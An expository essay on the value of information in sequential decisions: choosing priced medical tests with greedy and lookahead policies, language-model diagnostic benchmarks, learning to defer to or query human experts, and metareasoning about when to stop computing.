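A cap on spending per patient is easier to explain to a hospital, but it wastes money. A policy that puts a price on each test instead can stop early with easy patients and spend more on hard ones. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) proves that the best such policy does at least as well as the best capped policy with the same average spending. On one artificial dataset, the paper's uncapped policy reached 94.5% accuracy at an average cost of 4.61. The capped policy reached 86.5% with a cap of 5 and needed a cap of 7 to match the uncapped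 one.

Prices also change which tests a policy selects. *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) uses a heart-disease dataset with real test prices. When every test was given the same price, the policy favoured tests that are expensive in reality. With the real prices, it shifted to cheaper ones.

Because each result can change what is worth buying next, this is a sequential decision problem. Write L(x_S) for the expected loss from predicting now. The lowest achievable expected cost from a given state, V, satisfies

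V(x_S) = min{ L(x_S), minₐ [ α · cₐ + E V(x_S, Xₐ) ] }

The first entry is the cost of stopping. The second is the cost of the next test plus the expected cost of continuing optimally after its result. If only one more test were allowed, the equation would reduce to comparing the value of an observation with its cost, as in the payment example. With many tests, there are usually too many states to solve the equation exactly. Twenty yes/no tests, each positive, negative or not yet run, already give about 3.5 billion states.

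### One round of the greedy method

The usual shortcut is to ignore all later purchases and buy whichever test looks best now. "Best" generally means most informative about the label. Entropy measures uncertainty about the label as H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain diagnosis and 1 bit for two equally likely ones. The conditional mutual information between an unseen feature and the label is the amount by which seeing the feature is expected to lower that entropy, given what the policy has already observed:

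I(Y; Xₐ | x_S) = H(Y | x_S) − E[ H(Y | x_S, Xₐ) ]

The greedy method estimates this quantity for every unseen feature, divides it by the feature's price, buys the feature with the highest ratio and adds the result to the state. It repeats this until the money runs out or no remaining feature seems worth buying. All the greedy methods in *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of acquisition methods, use this rule and differ only in how they estimate the information. Some simulate the unseen results with a generative model, and others train a network to estimate the information or pick the feature directly.

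In a hypothetical case, a patient has a disease with probability 0.5, and a wrong diagnosis costs the equivalent of $1,000. Three tests are available, and their errors are independent.

| Test | Correct | Price | Information | Information per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside check | 60% | $5 | 0.029 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Blood test | 80% | $20 | 0.278 bits | 1.39 bits |
| Scan | 95% | $200 | 0.714 bits | 0.36 bits |

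The scan is the most informative test, but the blood test gives the most information per dollar, so the greedy method selects the blood test. If it comes back positive, the probability of disease rises to 0.8. In the next round, the scan offers 0.492 bits, or 0.25 bits per $100, and the bedside check offers 0.019 bits, or 0.37 bits per $100, so the method would select the check.

If the agent diagnoses the disease now, it will be wrong 20% of the time, for an expected loss of $200. The scan would lower the error rate to 5%, saving $150, but it costs $200. The check by itself would save nothing, because the disease would remain the more likely diagnosis whatever the result. An agent that compares each test's immediate saving with its price would therefore stop testing here.

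An agent that plans two tests ahead does slightly better. It buys the check and stops if the result is positive. If the result is negative, the probability of disease falls to about 0.73, and the scan would then save about $223, which is $23 more than its price. A negative result comes up 44% of the time, so the check saves $10 on average and costs $5. An agent using the information rule would also buy the check, but it could not tell from the number of bits that the scan is worth $200 only after a negative result.

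Choosing tests to minimize entropy can also make the final diagnosis less accurate. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares two beliefs about three possible classes. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 have an entropy of 1.18 bits. The greedy method ranks the first higher because its entropy is lower, but a doctor who has to name one disease would be right half the time with the first and 70% of the time with the second.

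### Two tests that work only together

Now suppose that two genetic markers are each present in half of all patients, independently of each other, and that a patient has the disease if and only if exactly one marker is present. The diagnosis is then the parity of two fair bits. Testing for either marker alone leaves the probability of disease at 0.5, so it provides 0 bits of information about the diagnosis. Testing for both provides 1 bit, which is enough to determine the diagnosis.

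If each marker test costs $50 and a wrong diagnosis still costs $1,000, buying both tests costs $100 in total, while guessing costs $500 on average. An agent using the greedy method values each test at zero, so it guesses. If the $5 bedside check from the earlier case is also available, the agent buys it, for an expected total of $405, but still values the marker tests at zero afterwards. The full equation correctly favors buying both marker tests because it counts what the first makes possible. Once one marker is known, a $50 test for the other saves the $500 expected cost of guessing.

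If a greedy policy had to spend $100 on the two markers and had no other tests to choose from, it would buy one at random, and its calculation would then show the value of the other. The policy fails because it can stop before buying either marker, or because it spends the money on a weaker test with a small immediate benefit.

Norcliffe and colleagues analyse a milder failure of the greedy method. One of d yes/no features determines the label, and an additional feature, the indicator, shows which one. The best policy needs two measurements, first the indicator and then the feature it identifies. The indicator alone carries no information about the label, so the greedy method starts with one of the other features. That measurement is wasted unless it is the right feature, so the greedy method averages 3 − 1/d measurements.

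This requires at most one extra test, but the loss can grow. Schütz and colleagues built an artificial dataset, CUBE-NM, in which a context feature shows which of n blocks of ten features matters for the case at hand. They prove that, without noise, the greedy method must acquire 13(2n + 1)/16 features on average to be certain of the label. With five blocks that is about 8.9, while the best policy needs only 3.25.

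### When greedy choice is good enough

Greedy choice is often fine, and Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a condition under which it comes with a guarantee. Write ψ for the results seen so far and Δ(a | ψ) for the expected gain in the objective from buying test a next. The objective is adaptive submodular if

Δ(a | ψ) ≥ Δ(a | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more. In other words, no test becomes more useful as other results come in. Sensors that each cover part of a field are a natural example, because a new sensor adds less when working sensors already cover much of the ground.

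If the expected gains are also never negative, Golovin and Krause prove that a greedy policy with k equally priced tests achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best policy with k tests. Running the best policy's k tests now would close the gap between the greedy policy's current value and the best policy's final value. Since no test gains value by coming later, at least one test available now has an expected gain of at least 1/k of that gap. The greedy policy picks the test with the largest expected gain, so each test leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap in expectation. After k tests, the expected remaining share is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is below 1/e.

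The guarantee improves if the greedy policy can run more tests than the policy it is compared with, reaching 86% with twice as many. If the greedy policy relies on rough estimates, but each test it picks has at least half the expected gain of the best one available, the guarantee falls to 39%. This matters in practice because every method has to estimate the conditional mutual information.

The two markers violate the condition because the second marker's value rises from 0 bits at the start to 1 bit after the first marker is tested. The greedy policy may therefore gain none of the available value. Golovin and Krause informally describe their condition as an absence of synergies between items. Their hardest counterexamples are "treasure hunts", in which groups of items jointly encode a location.

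Sometimes a different score restores the guarantee. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) shows that greedy information gain can also perform poorly when observations are noisy, and proposes another greedy method. It lists the possible combinations of test results and links every pair that calls for different diagnoses, weighting each link by the product of the two combinations' probabilities. A test's score is the total weight of the links it is expected to remove. The two markers have four combinations and four links. Reading the first marker removes three links and reading the second removes the last, so the first marker now gets a positive score. The method's expected cost is provably competitive with that of the best policy. It can still waste money on irrelevant tests, because a third marker with no connection to the disease would also rule out half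 the combinations and get the same score as the first.

### Learning to look further ahead

Reinforcement learning tries to solve the full equation by trial and error. A program practises on complete patient records with the test results hidden. It receives a penalty for each result it reveals and a reward for an accurate final prediction. Over many runs, it can learn that a test with no immediate benefit leads to better diagnoses later.

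Reinforcement learning often fails to learn the delayed value of a test. Schütz and colleagues compared greedy methods, reinforcement learning and fixed lists of features on 11 datasets, including medical records, images and bank marketing. They plotted which features two of the reinforcement-learning methods acquired on CUBE-NM, an artificial dataset. One learned to acquire the context feature consistently, though not always first, and the other never acquired it. Results from many of the reinforcement-learning methods also varied a lot between runs. Greedy methods were often among the best on real data, where test results seldom had the delayed value built into the artificial datasets. On the diabetes, intensive-care and bank marketing data, using one fixed list of features for everybody was among the top performers under a limited budget.

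Norcliffe and colleagues' method, SEFA, uses learned encodings instead of reinforcement learning. A network turns each feature, seen or unseen, into a few numbers with some randomness in them. SEFA samples these numbers many times and measures how strongly the predicted probability of each diagnosis responds to each feature's numbers in each sample. It averages the responses, giving more weight to likelier diagnoses, and selects the feature with the highest score to observe next. Because each sample includes possible values for features not yet observed, a feature can score well for what it would mean in combination with others.

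They tested this on three artificial problems in which one feature determines which of the others matter. In the third, every case has five relevant features. SEFA had to acquire 5.08 features on average before it had all five. The two greedy methods, GDFS and DIME, needed 5.59 and 5.67, the two reinforcement-learning methods 5.85 and 8.20, and a random order 9.99.

Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani later compared SEFA with their own method, NM-PPG, and six other baselines on 12 datasets. During training, NM-PPG replaces each all-or-nothing purchase with a smooth approximation, which makes it possible to calculate how a small change in an early choice would affect the final loss. The table shows some of their results without a spending cap. The scores summarise accuracy, or a similar measure for unbalanced datasets, over a range of costs, and higher is better.

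| Method | Approach | 4 artificial datasets | 8 real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NM-PPG | Gradients through the whole sequence | 0.894 | 0.705 |
| GSMRL | Reinforcement learning | 0.895 | 0.687 |
| Opportunistic Learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.876 | 0.623 |
| SEFA | Learned encodings | 0.873 | 0.623 |
| GDFS | Greedy | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| DIME | Greedy | 0.583 | 0.675 |

The greedy methods are far behind on the four artificial datasets, all of which contain features with delayed value. On the real datasets, GDFS is only 0.023 behind the best method and well ahead of SEFA. SEFA was designed for capped spending, but even with a cap it scored 0.653 on real data to GDFS's 0.686. Looking ahead did help on some medical data. On a mortality dataset and a breast cancer dataset, NM-PPG learned to start with screening measurements that had no immediate predictive value and use them to choose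 later tests. I don't expect a hospital to know in advance which kind of dataset it has, and Schütz and colleagues name that as an open question.

All these methods need fresh training for each new task, usually on complete records. Real records have gaps, because doctors order an expensive scan only for some patients. *Learning-To-Measure* (Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model on many varied tasks with different patterns of missing data. The model then needs no further training for a new task. It takes a table of past cases, gaps included, and the new patient's results so far, and outputs a prediction and the next feature to measure. This is called in-context acquisition, by analogy with language models that learn a task from examples in their prompt.

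Kobayashi and colleagues compared the model with GDFS, DIME and a reinforcement-learning method, each trained separately for every task, on breast cancer, particle physics, hospital and image data. Their model predicted consistently better, especially when there were few labelled cases and many gaps in the data. The standard version is still greedy, so it would have the same trouble with the two markers. A version that looks one step further ahead did better than the greedy one on 200 artificial tasks, including those where lookahead should not matter.

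The method assumes that all tests cost the same and that the recorded features fully explain which results are missing. If doctors ordered scans for patients who looked unwell and nobody recorded how those patients looked, the second assumption fails, and no one can detect the failure from the data.

*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), by Meng, Ding and colleagues, uses complete training records more directly. For each training patient, a "teacher" calculation is given the diagnosis and the results of all the tests not yet bought, and it ranks those tests by how much each would improve the prediction. A second program is trained to reproduce the ranking using only the results already seen. On data from patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, this second program achieved 90% of the possible accuracy gain at under a quarter of the full cost of testing.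 However, the teacher looks only one test ahead, so it too would rank either marker as useless on its own.

Meng and colleagues also estimated that a program seeing only the results so far could match at most 30% to 53% of the teacher's choices, depending on the dataset, because two patients with identical results may need different tests next. The program's diagnoses can still be good, since the teacher chooses with hindsight and a sensible second-best test may do nearly as well.

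### Language models that order tests at a price

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) applied the same idea to difficult real cases. Their benchmark turns 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into step-by-step exercises. Each begins with a summary of two or three sentences, after which the doctor or program can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

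A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request. If the published case does not mention a requested test, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the request was off track. A second language model grades the final diagnosis, counting it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. Each visit costs $300 however many questions it includes, and test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

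Nori and colleagues compared a range of language models with 21 American and British doctors who had a median of 12 years' experience. They also built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests to tell them apart, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes. The MAI-DxO figures below are for the system running on OpenAI's o3.

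| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (56 most recent cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel saved money mainly by choosing better questions and tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The plain o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

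The benchmark assigns a dollar cost to tests but not to mistakes, so it cannot show when a system should have stopped testing. Going from the budgeted panel to the combined panels adds 5.6 percentage points of accuracy for about $4,800 more per patient, or roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth the money depends on the disease, and for a treatable cancer it might well be.

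The comparison with doctors is the weakest part of the study. The doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, because the published answers were online. All of them were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to a specialist. They also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. This difference probably did not help the models, which tended to do better on those 56. The journal chose the cases for their difficulty and none of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms, a main danger of ordering many tests. Their cost estimates also leave out pain, risk and waiting time.

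Another concern is that the Gatekeeper knows the diagnosis when it invents results. Doctors reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave the diagnosis away. A slight bias spread across many invented results would be harder to notice in such a review.

### Tests that are not on the list

The acquisition methods trained on tables of patient data can buy only features that have a column in the table, so they cannot distinguish two kinds of patient if no column records the difference. Suppose two poisons are equally likely, need different antidotes and give the same result on every listed test. A policy could buy every test and still assign each poison a probability of 0.5. It does best to guess without buying any tests, for an expected loss of $500 if a mistake costs $1,000. A $5 question about what the patient drank might identify the poison,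 for a net gain of $495, but the policy cannot ask it.

Better planning cannot help here, because the equation for V takes its minimum over listed tests only. Looking ahead worked for the two markers because both were on the list. The data also contain no clear warning sign. A predictor that still makes mistakes when given every available feature may do so because of pure chance or because a useful feature is missing from the data, and its error rate is the same in both cases.

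Language models have more freedom in Microsoft's benchmark because they write their requests in ordinary words, so the panel could ask about hand sanitiser without anyone having listed it as an option. The plain o3 model had the same freedom but never asked the question that would have settled the case. A model can only ask about the possibilities it generates. If those don't settle the case, somebody else has to supply the missing distinction, either by taking over the case or by adding the feature to the model.

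## Handing a case to an expert or asking the expert for a fact

A machine that helps prioritise emergency room patients may have their vital signs but not their oral history, which a doctor can get by talking to them. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) use this example in *To Ask or Not to Ask* to compare two ways of involving the doctor. The machine can defer the decision to the doctor, or it can ask for the history and decide using both that and the vital signs.

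### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to decide which inputs it handles and which it passes to an expert. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed it as a replacement for older methods in which a model simply declines to answer when it is unsure. Write f(x) for the machine's prediction on input x, e for the expert's prediction, y for the truth and c for the cost of the expert's time. The selector s(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. In its simplest form, the loss for one case is:

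(1 − s(x)) · 1[f(x) ≠ y] + s(x) · (1[e ≠ y] + c)

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss counts the mistakes of whoever decides. The older methods add a fixed penalty for every case the model declines. Madras and colleagues show that this is a special case of deferring to an expert, in which the expert does equally well on every input.

Real experts do better on some inputs than on others, so the machine's uncertainty is a poor guide to when it should defer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives the best rule for a pair of predictors, which is to defer when

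P(expert is right | x) − P(machine is right | x) > c

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) reaches a similar result for a human expert who can take only a fixed share of the cases. The system should give the expert the cases where the machine's expected error exceeds the human's by the most.

Madras and colleagues illustrate the point with melanoma, a skin cancer. A model may be very inaccurate on non-pigmented melanoma, and the doctor even less accurate. The accuracies below are invented, and each kind of lesion makes up half the cases.

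| Lesion | Machine | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 90% | 97% |
| Non-pigmented | 60% | 55% |

The machine alone is right 75% of the time and the doctor alone 76%. If the machine defers to the doctor on non-pigmented lesions, where its confidence is lowest, the system's accuracy falls to 72.5%. If it defers on pigmented lesions instead, accuracy rises to 78.5%, even though its confidence on those is already 90%.

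### Why switching is not enough

The system in the melanoma example beats both of its members because each is better on a different kind of case. On any single input, though, its accuracy is a weighted average of theirs:

(1 − s(x)) · P(machine is right | x) + s(x) · P(expert is right | x)

A system that hands each case to either a machine or an expert can do no better on any case than the better of the two. Pugnana and colleagues show how much information this can leave unused. In their example, the vital signs and the oral history each take one of two values, and each of the four combinations corresponds to a different diagnosis. The machine has only the vital signs, so it can narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities and must guess between them. The expert uses only the history and must also guess between two. Both are right 50% of the time, and so is any rule that switches between them.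 A system that combines the history with the vital signs is always right.

The same happens with a parity label like the one for the two genetic markers. If the machine has one marker and the doctor has the other, each scores 50%, and so does switching between them. A machine that gets the second marker from the doctor by asking for it scores 100%.

The 50% for switching depends on both parties guessing at random. Suppose the doctor in the four-diagnosis example always assumes that the vital signs are normal. She is then right about every patient whose vital signs are normal. The machine has the vital signs, so it could defer on exactly those patients and reach 75% overall, which is still well below what it would achieve by asking her one question.

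### Learning to ask

Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative learning to ask. It has a standard predictor that uses only x, an enriched predictor that also uses the expert's feedback h, and a selector that decides from x alone whether to request h. The feedback might be a test result, a written report or the expert's own diagnosis. If the system may consult the expert on at most a share β of cases, the best selector asks when

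E[loss of standard predictor | x] − E[loss of enriched predictor | x] > τ

The threshold τ is the lowest non-negative value that keeps requests within the budget. With a budget of 20%, the system asks about the 20% of patients for whom it expects the answer to help most, or fewer if it expects the answer to help less than 20% of patients.

They train the three parts either jointly or sequentially. In the sequential version, they train the enriched predictor first and then treat it as the expert in an ordinary learning-to-defer problem.

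Their first test is an artificial task with four features. A decision tree simulates the expert using two of the features, and a small neural network uses the other two. At every budget, the joint version was more accurate than learning to defer. The sequential version did worse than learning to defer when the machine had to handle 70% or more of the cases alone. Its enriched predictor beat the simulated expert by roughly 20%, so the system came to rely on it and trained its standard predictor poorly.

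The second test used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each examined by at least three physicians for four conditions. The task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. When the feedback was only a verdict of "healthy" or "not healthy", learning to ask did no better than learning to defer, and every method was only slightly better than the expert alone. When the feedback was the share of physicians who reported each condition, learning to ask was up to about 5% more accurate. But with this feedback, it beat both the physicians and the machine only when it consulted the physicians on at least 95% of the images.

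The X-ray comparison also gives asking an advantage, because the richer feedback pools the opinions of several physicians, while the deferral system receives one simulated verdict drawn from those opinions. Some of the 5% may come from consulting more doctors rather than from combining their knowledge with the machine's.

### Knowledge that changes no decision

Pugnana and colleagues measure success by accuracy, but information can improve a belief without improving the decision, as with the payment agent's query with 20% errors. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that audits of human experts often test whether the expert's opinion improves the machine's predictions, when they should test whether it would change what the machine does.

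Their measure is called boundary regret. Let a* be the action that is best given x alone. After the expert gives answer h, the boundary regret is

maxₐ E[U(a) | x, h] − E[U(a*) | x, h]

which is what the machine would lose by sticking to its original plan. Averaged over the possible answers, this equals the value of information, as Shah and colleagues confirm with a computer-checked proof.

Suppose a machine estimates a 0.2 probability that a patient has a disease, and a radiologist's opinion would raise that to 0.7. The opinion changes the machine's report only if the threshold for reporting disease lies between those two probabilities. If correct reports of "disease" and "no disease" are worth the same, the threshold is 1/2, so the opinion changes the report. The threshold falls to 1/6 if a correct "disease" is worth five times as much, and rises to 5/6 if a correct "no disease" is worth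 five times as much. In both of those cases, the report is the same with or without the opinion.

Shah and colleagues tested these three thresholds on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists and five conditions. The last column of the table shows how often the radiologist's opinion was estimated to have no value for the decision, among the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the machine disagreed most.

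| Threshold for reporting disease | Decision at 0.2 | Decision at 0.7 | Strong disagreements with no decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Disease | Disease | 28.3% |
| 1/2 | No disease | Disease | 11.2% |
| 5/6 | No disease | No disease | 97.4% |

The radiologists' opinions contained information the machine lacked, and improved its predictions by 0.387 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information). Yet with the threshold at 5/6, the opinion never had any estimated value for 18 of the 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition.

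This affects which cases a hospital should send for review. When the threshold was 1/2 and staff could review 10% of cases, choosing cases by expected boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088. Choosing the cases closest to the threshold raised it by 0.074, and choosing those where the radiologist was expected to improve the prediction most raised it by 0.046. When the threshold was 5/6, no method usable in practice raised it by more than about 0.003.

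These estimates have weaknesses. They treat the majority view of the other four radiologists as the true diagnosis, and they rely on a fitted model to estimate how much each opinion should change the machine's probabilities. If that model underestimates how much a radiologist knows, it will also underestimate how often her opinion should change the decision.

### Correcting an answer, or advising the expert

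An expert's answer can be useful even when it is too inaccurate to adopt. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. A system that defers to the model has to use its forecast unchanged, while a system that only consults the model can subtract the bias once it has learned it.

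In a small example based on theirs, the true value is 0.3 above or below the machine's prediction with equal probability, and the expert's answer is always 0.3 too high. The machine and the expert then have the same squared error, 0.09, so deferring is not worth any fee. Subtracting 0.3 from the expert's answer removes the error, so the answer is worth a fee of up to 0.09.

The system has to learn the correction while deciding which answers to buy. Its corrected predictions are poor at first, so a good expert can look like a waste of money. If the system stops asking, it never gets the data to improve. The proposed algorithm estimates how much of its past error came from corrections it had not fully learned, and gives a bonus to experts whose value is still uncertain. Under the paper's assumptions, its average loss per round approaches that of an ideal system that knows the best corrections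 from the start.

The method's total cost was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged, across four data streams, one artificial and three based on weather records. On one of the weather streams, it asked an expert in 96% of rounds when the fee was lowest and in 0.1% when the fee was fifty times higher. The experts were other prediction models and simulated sensors, whose errors may be more consistent than a person's.

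The system can also give information to the expert. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose both which expert decides and what extra information that expert receives. In their illustration, a bank screening a payment for fraud can let either a transaction model or an account-security model decide, and can buy either the account's recent history or a report on the device used. Each invented figure below is an option's probability of error plus the fee for the information, counting a mistake as 1.

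| | No advice | History (fee 0.02) | Device report (fee 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction model | 0.10 | 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08 | 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12 |
| Security model | 0.14 | 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.15 | 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 |

The transaction model is the better choice without advice, but the best option overall is to buy the device report and give the case to the security model. A system that chose the expert before choosing the information would miss this option.

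On a fact-checking task and a fraud-detection task, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested. The margins over the closest alternative were small, such as 0.576 against 0.584 on fact-checking at one fee. Here too, all the experts were models.

### When the two cannot talk

Sometimes there is no time to ask a question. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study a human who either makes a decision or hands it to a machine without reviewing the machine's choice. The human and the machine each see only some features of a case, so they group cases differently. The paper calls each group of cases that look the same to one of them a category. The human hands over the categories in which she expects the machine to do better.

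Suppose a shopkeeper has to order extra boxes of umbrellas for the next day. She knows whether there will be a festival, and her ordering program has a perfect rain forecast. All four combinations of festival and rain are equally likely, and the loss is the square of the error in the order. The numbers follow one of Greenwood and colleagues' examples.

| Right number of extra boxes | Dry | Rain |
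|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 1 |
| Festival | 0 | 10 |

The program that does best working alone orders 0 boxes when it is dry and 5.5 when it rains, the average of 1 and 10. Its average loss is about 10.1. The shopkeeper would order 0.5 boxes on an ordinary day, for a loss of 0.25, so she keeps those days and hands the festivals to the program. Their combined average loss is about 5.2.

A program that orders 10 boxes whenever it rains is much worse alone, with an average loss of about 20.3. But the shopkeeper will still use it only for festivals, where it is always right, so the joint loss falls to 0.125. If a rainy festival required 100 boxes instead of 10, the best standalone program would leave a joint loss of about 613, while the best delegate would still leave 0.125. This difference can grow without limit.

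The better program works because it can infer from being handed the decision that there is a festival. Deferring carried the same kind of implicit message in the File Deletion Game, but here the designer has built the response to it into the program. If the shopkeeper could tell the program about the festival directly, the loss would be zero.

To find the best delegate, a designer has to choose which of the human's categories the machine should be good at, and the number of possible choices doubles with each additional category. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of possible situations. They find efficient methods for some cases, such as when the right action is the sum of two parts, one depending on the human's features and the other on the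 machine's, and the two sets of features are independent.

A company might instead release a general-purpose program, see where people use it, retrain it for those uses and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process always settles on a design, but not always the best one. In one of their examples, the final program does nearly the opposite of what the best one does. In simulations with simpler tasks, the results were usually close to the best possible.

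### When to hand over the whole case

In principle, asking should never be less accurate than deferring. Pugnana and colleagues point out that deferral is a special case of their method, in which the expert's feedback is her decision and the predictor that receives it copies it. A perfectly trained system that could ask for everything the expert knows, including her decision, would do at least as well as she does. Full deferral is better when the system is imperfectly trained or cannot ask for all of this.

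The expert may be unable to express what she knows as an input the machine can use. Doctors assessing internal bleeding consider whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a standard nine-item risk score leaves out. A machine could ask for that fact, since the answer is yes or no. Greenwood and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an emergency doctor refers a patient to a specialist. The two can share the medical history but not necessarily the intuition behind a diagnosis. If a doctor who examines the patient is right 90% of the time, and the machine is right 85% of the time using her answers to a form, the machine should defer to her unless her decision takes enough extra time to outweigh the difference in accuracy.

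The machine may also use the expert's answer badly. To estimate how much the answer overlaps with the information it already has, it needs past cases that record both the expert's feedback and the outcome, and a hospital may have few of them. People also have difficulty accounting for overlap. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI recommendations, describes a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap with their own information.

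Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A machine detects a shadow and estimates the probability at 80%, and a doctor who sees the same shadow also says 80%. If the machine combines the two estimates as if they were independent, it multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. The probability should stay at 80%, because the doctor's opinion adds no new information. If the threshold for reporting the disease is 5/6, or about 83%, the machine would wrongly switch to reporting it, while the doctor deciding alone would not.

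## A program deciding whether to think longer

A chess program can gain information before it moves only by examining more lines of play, which uses up time on its clock. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selecting Computations* that I. J. Good proposed in 1968 using the value of information to guide this search. The program would examine a line only if the expected improvement in its move justified the time.

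### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a general theory on this idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason, and its central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines this value as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent runs a computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the thinking involved. An agent should stop thinking and act once no available computation has a positive value.

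Hay and colleagues turn this into a sequential problem, which they call a metalevel decision problem. In an ordinary decision problem, actions change the world. Here the actions are computations, each of which costs c and changes only the agent's belief b. Write μᵢ(b) for the expected utility of option i under that belief. The best achievable value V then satisfies

V(b) = max{ maxᵢ μᵢ(b), max_E [ −c + E V(b after E) ] }

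This has the same form as the equation for choosing medical tests, with a computation E in place of a test and values in place of costs.

### A known option worth 0.7

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. One is worth 0.7 for certain. The other is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent initially considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, but each trial subtracts c from the value it ends up with. After n trials with s successes, its estimate of the success rate is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

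| Trials so far | Probability of getting there | Estimated success rate | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | Known |
| One failure | 1/2 | 1/3 | Known |
| One success | 1/2 | 2/3 | Known |
| Two successes | 1/3 | 3/4 | Uncertain |
| Three successes | 1/4 | 4/5 | Uncertain |

A single trial cannot change the choice, because even a success raises the estimate only to 2/3, which is less than 0.7. An agent that decides whether to run the next trial as if no other could follow will therefore take the 0.7 immediately, however small the penalty for each trial.

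Suppose the agent plans to run a second trial if the first succeeds. Two successes happen with probability 1/3 and raise the value of its choice from 0.7 to 0.75, so the plan gains 1/60 on average. The agent always runs the first trial and runs the second half the time, for an expected cost of 1.5c. The plan is worthwhile if c is below 1/90, or about 0.011.

Planning further ahead helps a little more. If a third trial fails after two successes, the estimate drops to 3/5 and the agent returns to the known option. Allowing for that trial raises the average gain to 0.025 and the expected cost to about 1.83c, so starting to simulate is worthwhile as long as c is no more than about 0.0136. Above that, no plan does better than taking the 0.7.

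### How long the best policy thinks

Hay and colleagues call the one-step rule the myopic policy. They prove that if an agent using it runs a computation, the best policy would also run one, because running one computation and then stopping is a possible policy and already beats stopping now. The reverse does not hold, as the 0.7 example shows, so when the rule is wrong about whether to continue, it is always because it stops too early.

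They also give a condition under which stopping now is optimal, which is that the rule would have the agent stop both now and in every state it could reach by computing further. The 0.7 example doesn't meet this condition. At a cost of 0.01, an agent using the one-step rule would not run the first trial, but it would run the second if the first had already succeeded.

Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. This is because computations, like observations, can never be worth more than perfect information, and the best policy's expected gain from computing is at least c times the expected number of computations. In the example, knowing the uncertain option's success rate exactly would be worth 0.045, so when c is 0.01 the best policy runs at most 4.5 trials on average. For this kind of problem, Hay and colleagues also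 prove a limit on the number of trials in any single run, which here is 18.

Other problems have no such limit on a single run. In one example, the known option is worth 1/2 and the other has a success rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, both equally likely. Perfect information is worth 1/12, or about 0.083. If each trial reduces the agent's total reward by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. If they keep alternating, the agent has lost 0.085 after 17 trials, more than perfect information was worth, and it should still continue. Whenever the counts are level, its belief is the same as at the start, and it cannot recover what it has already lost.

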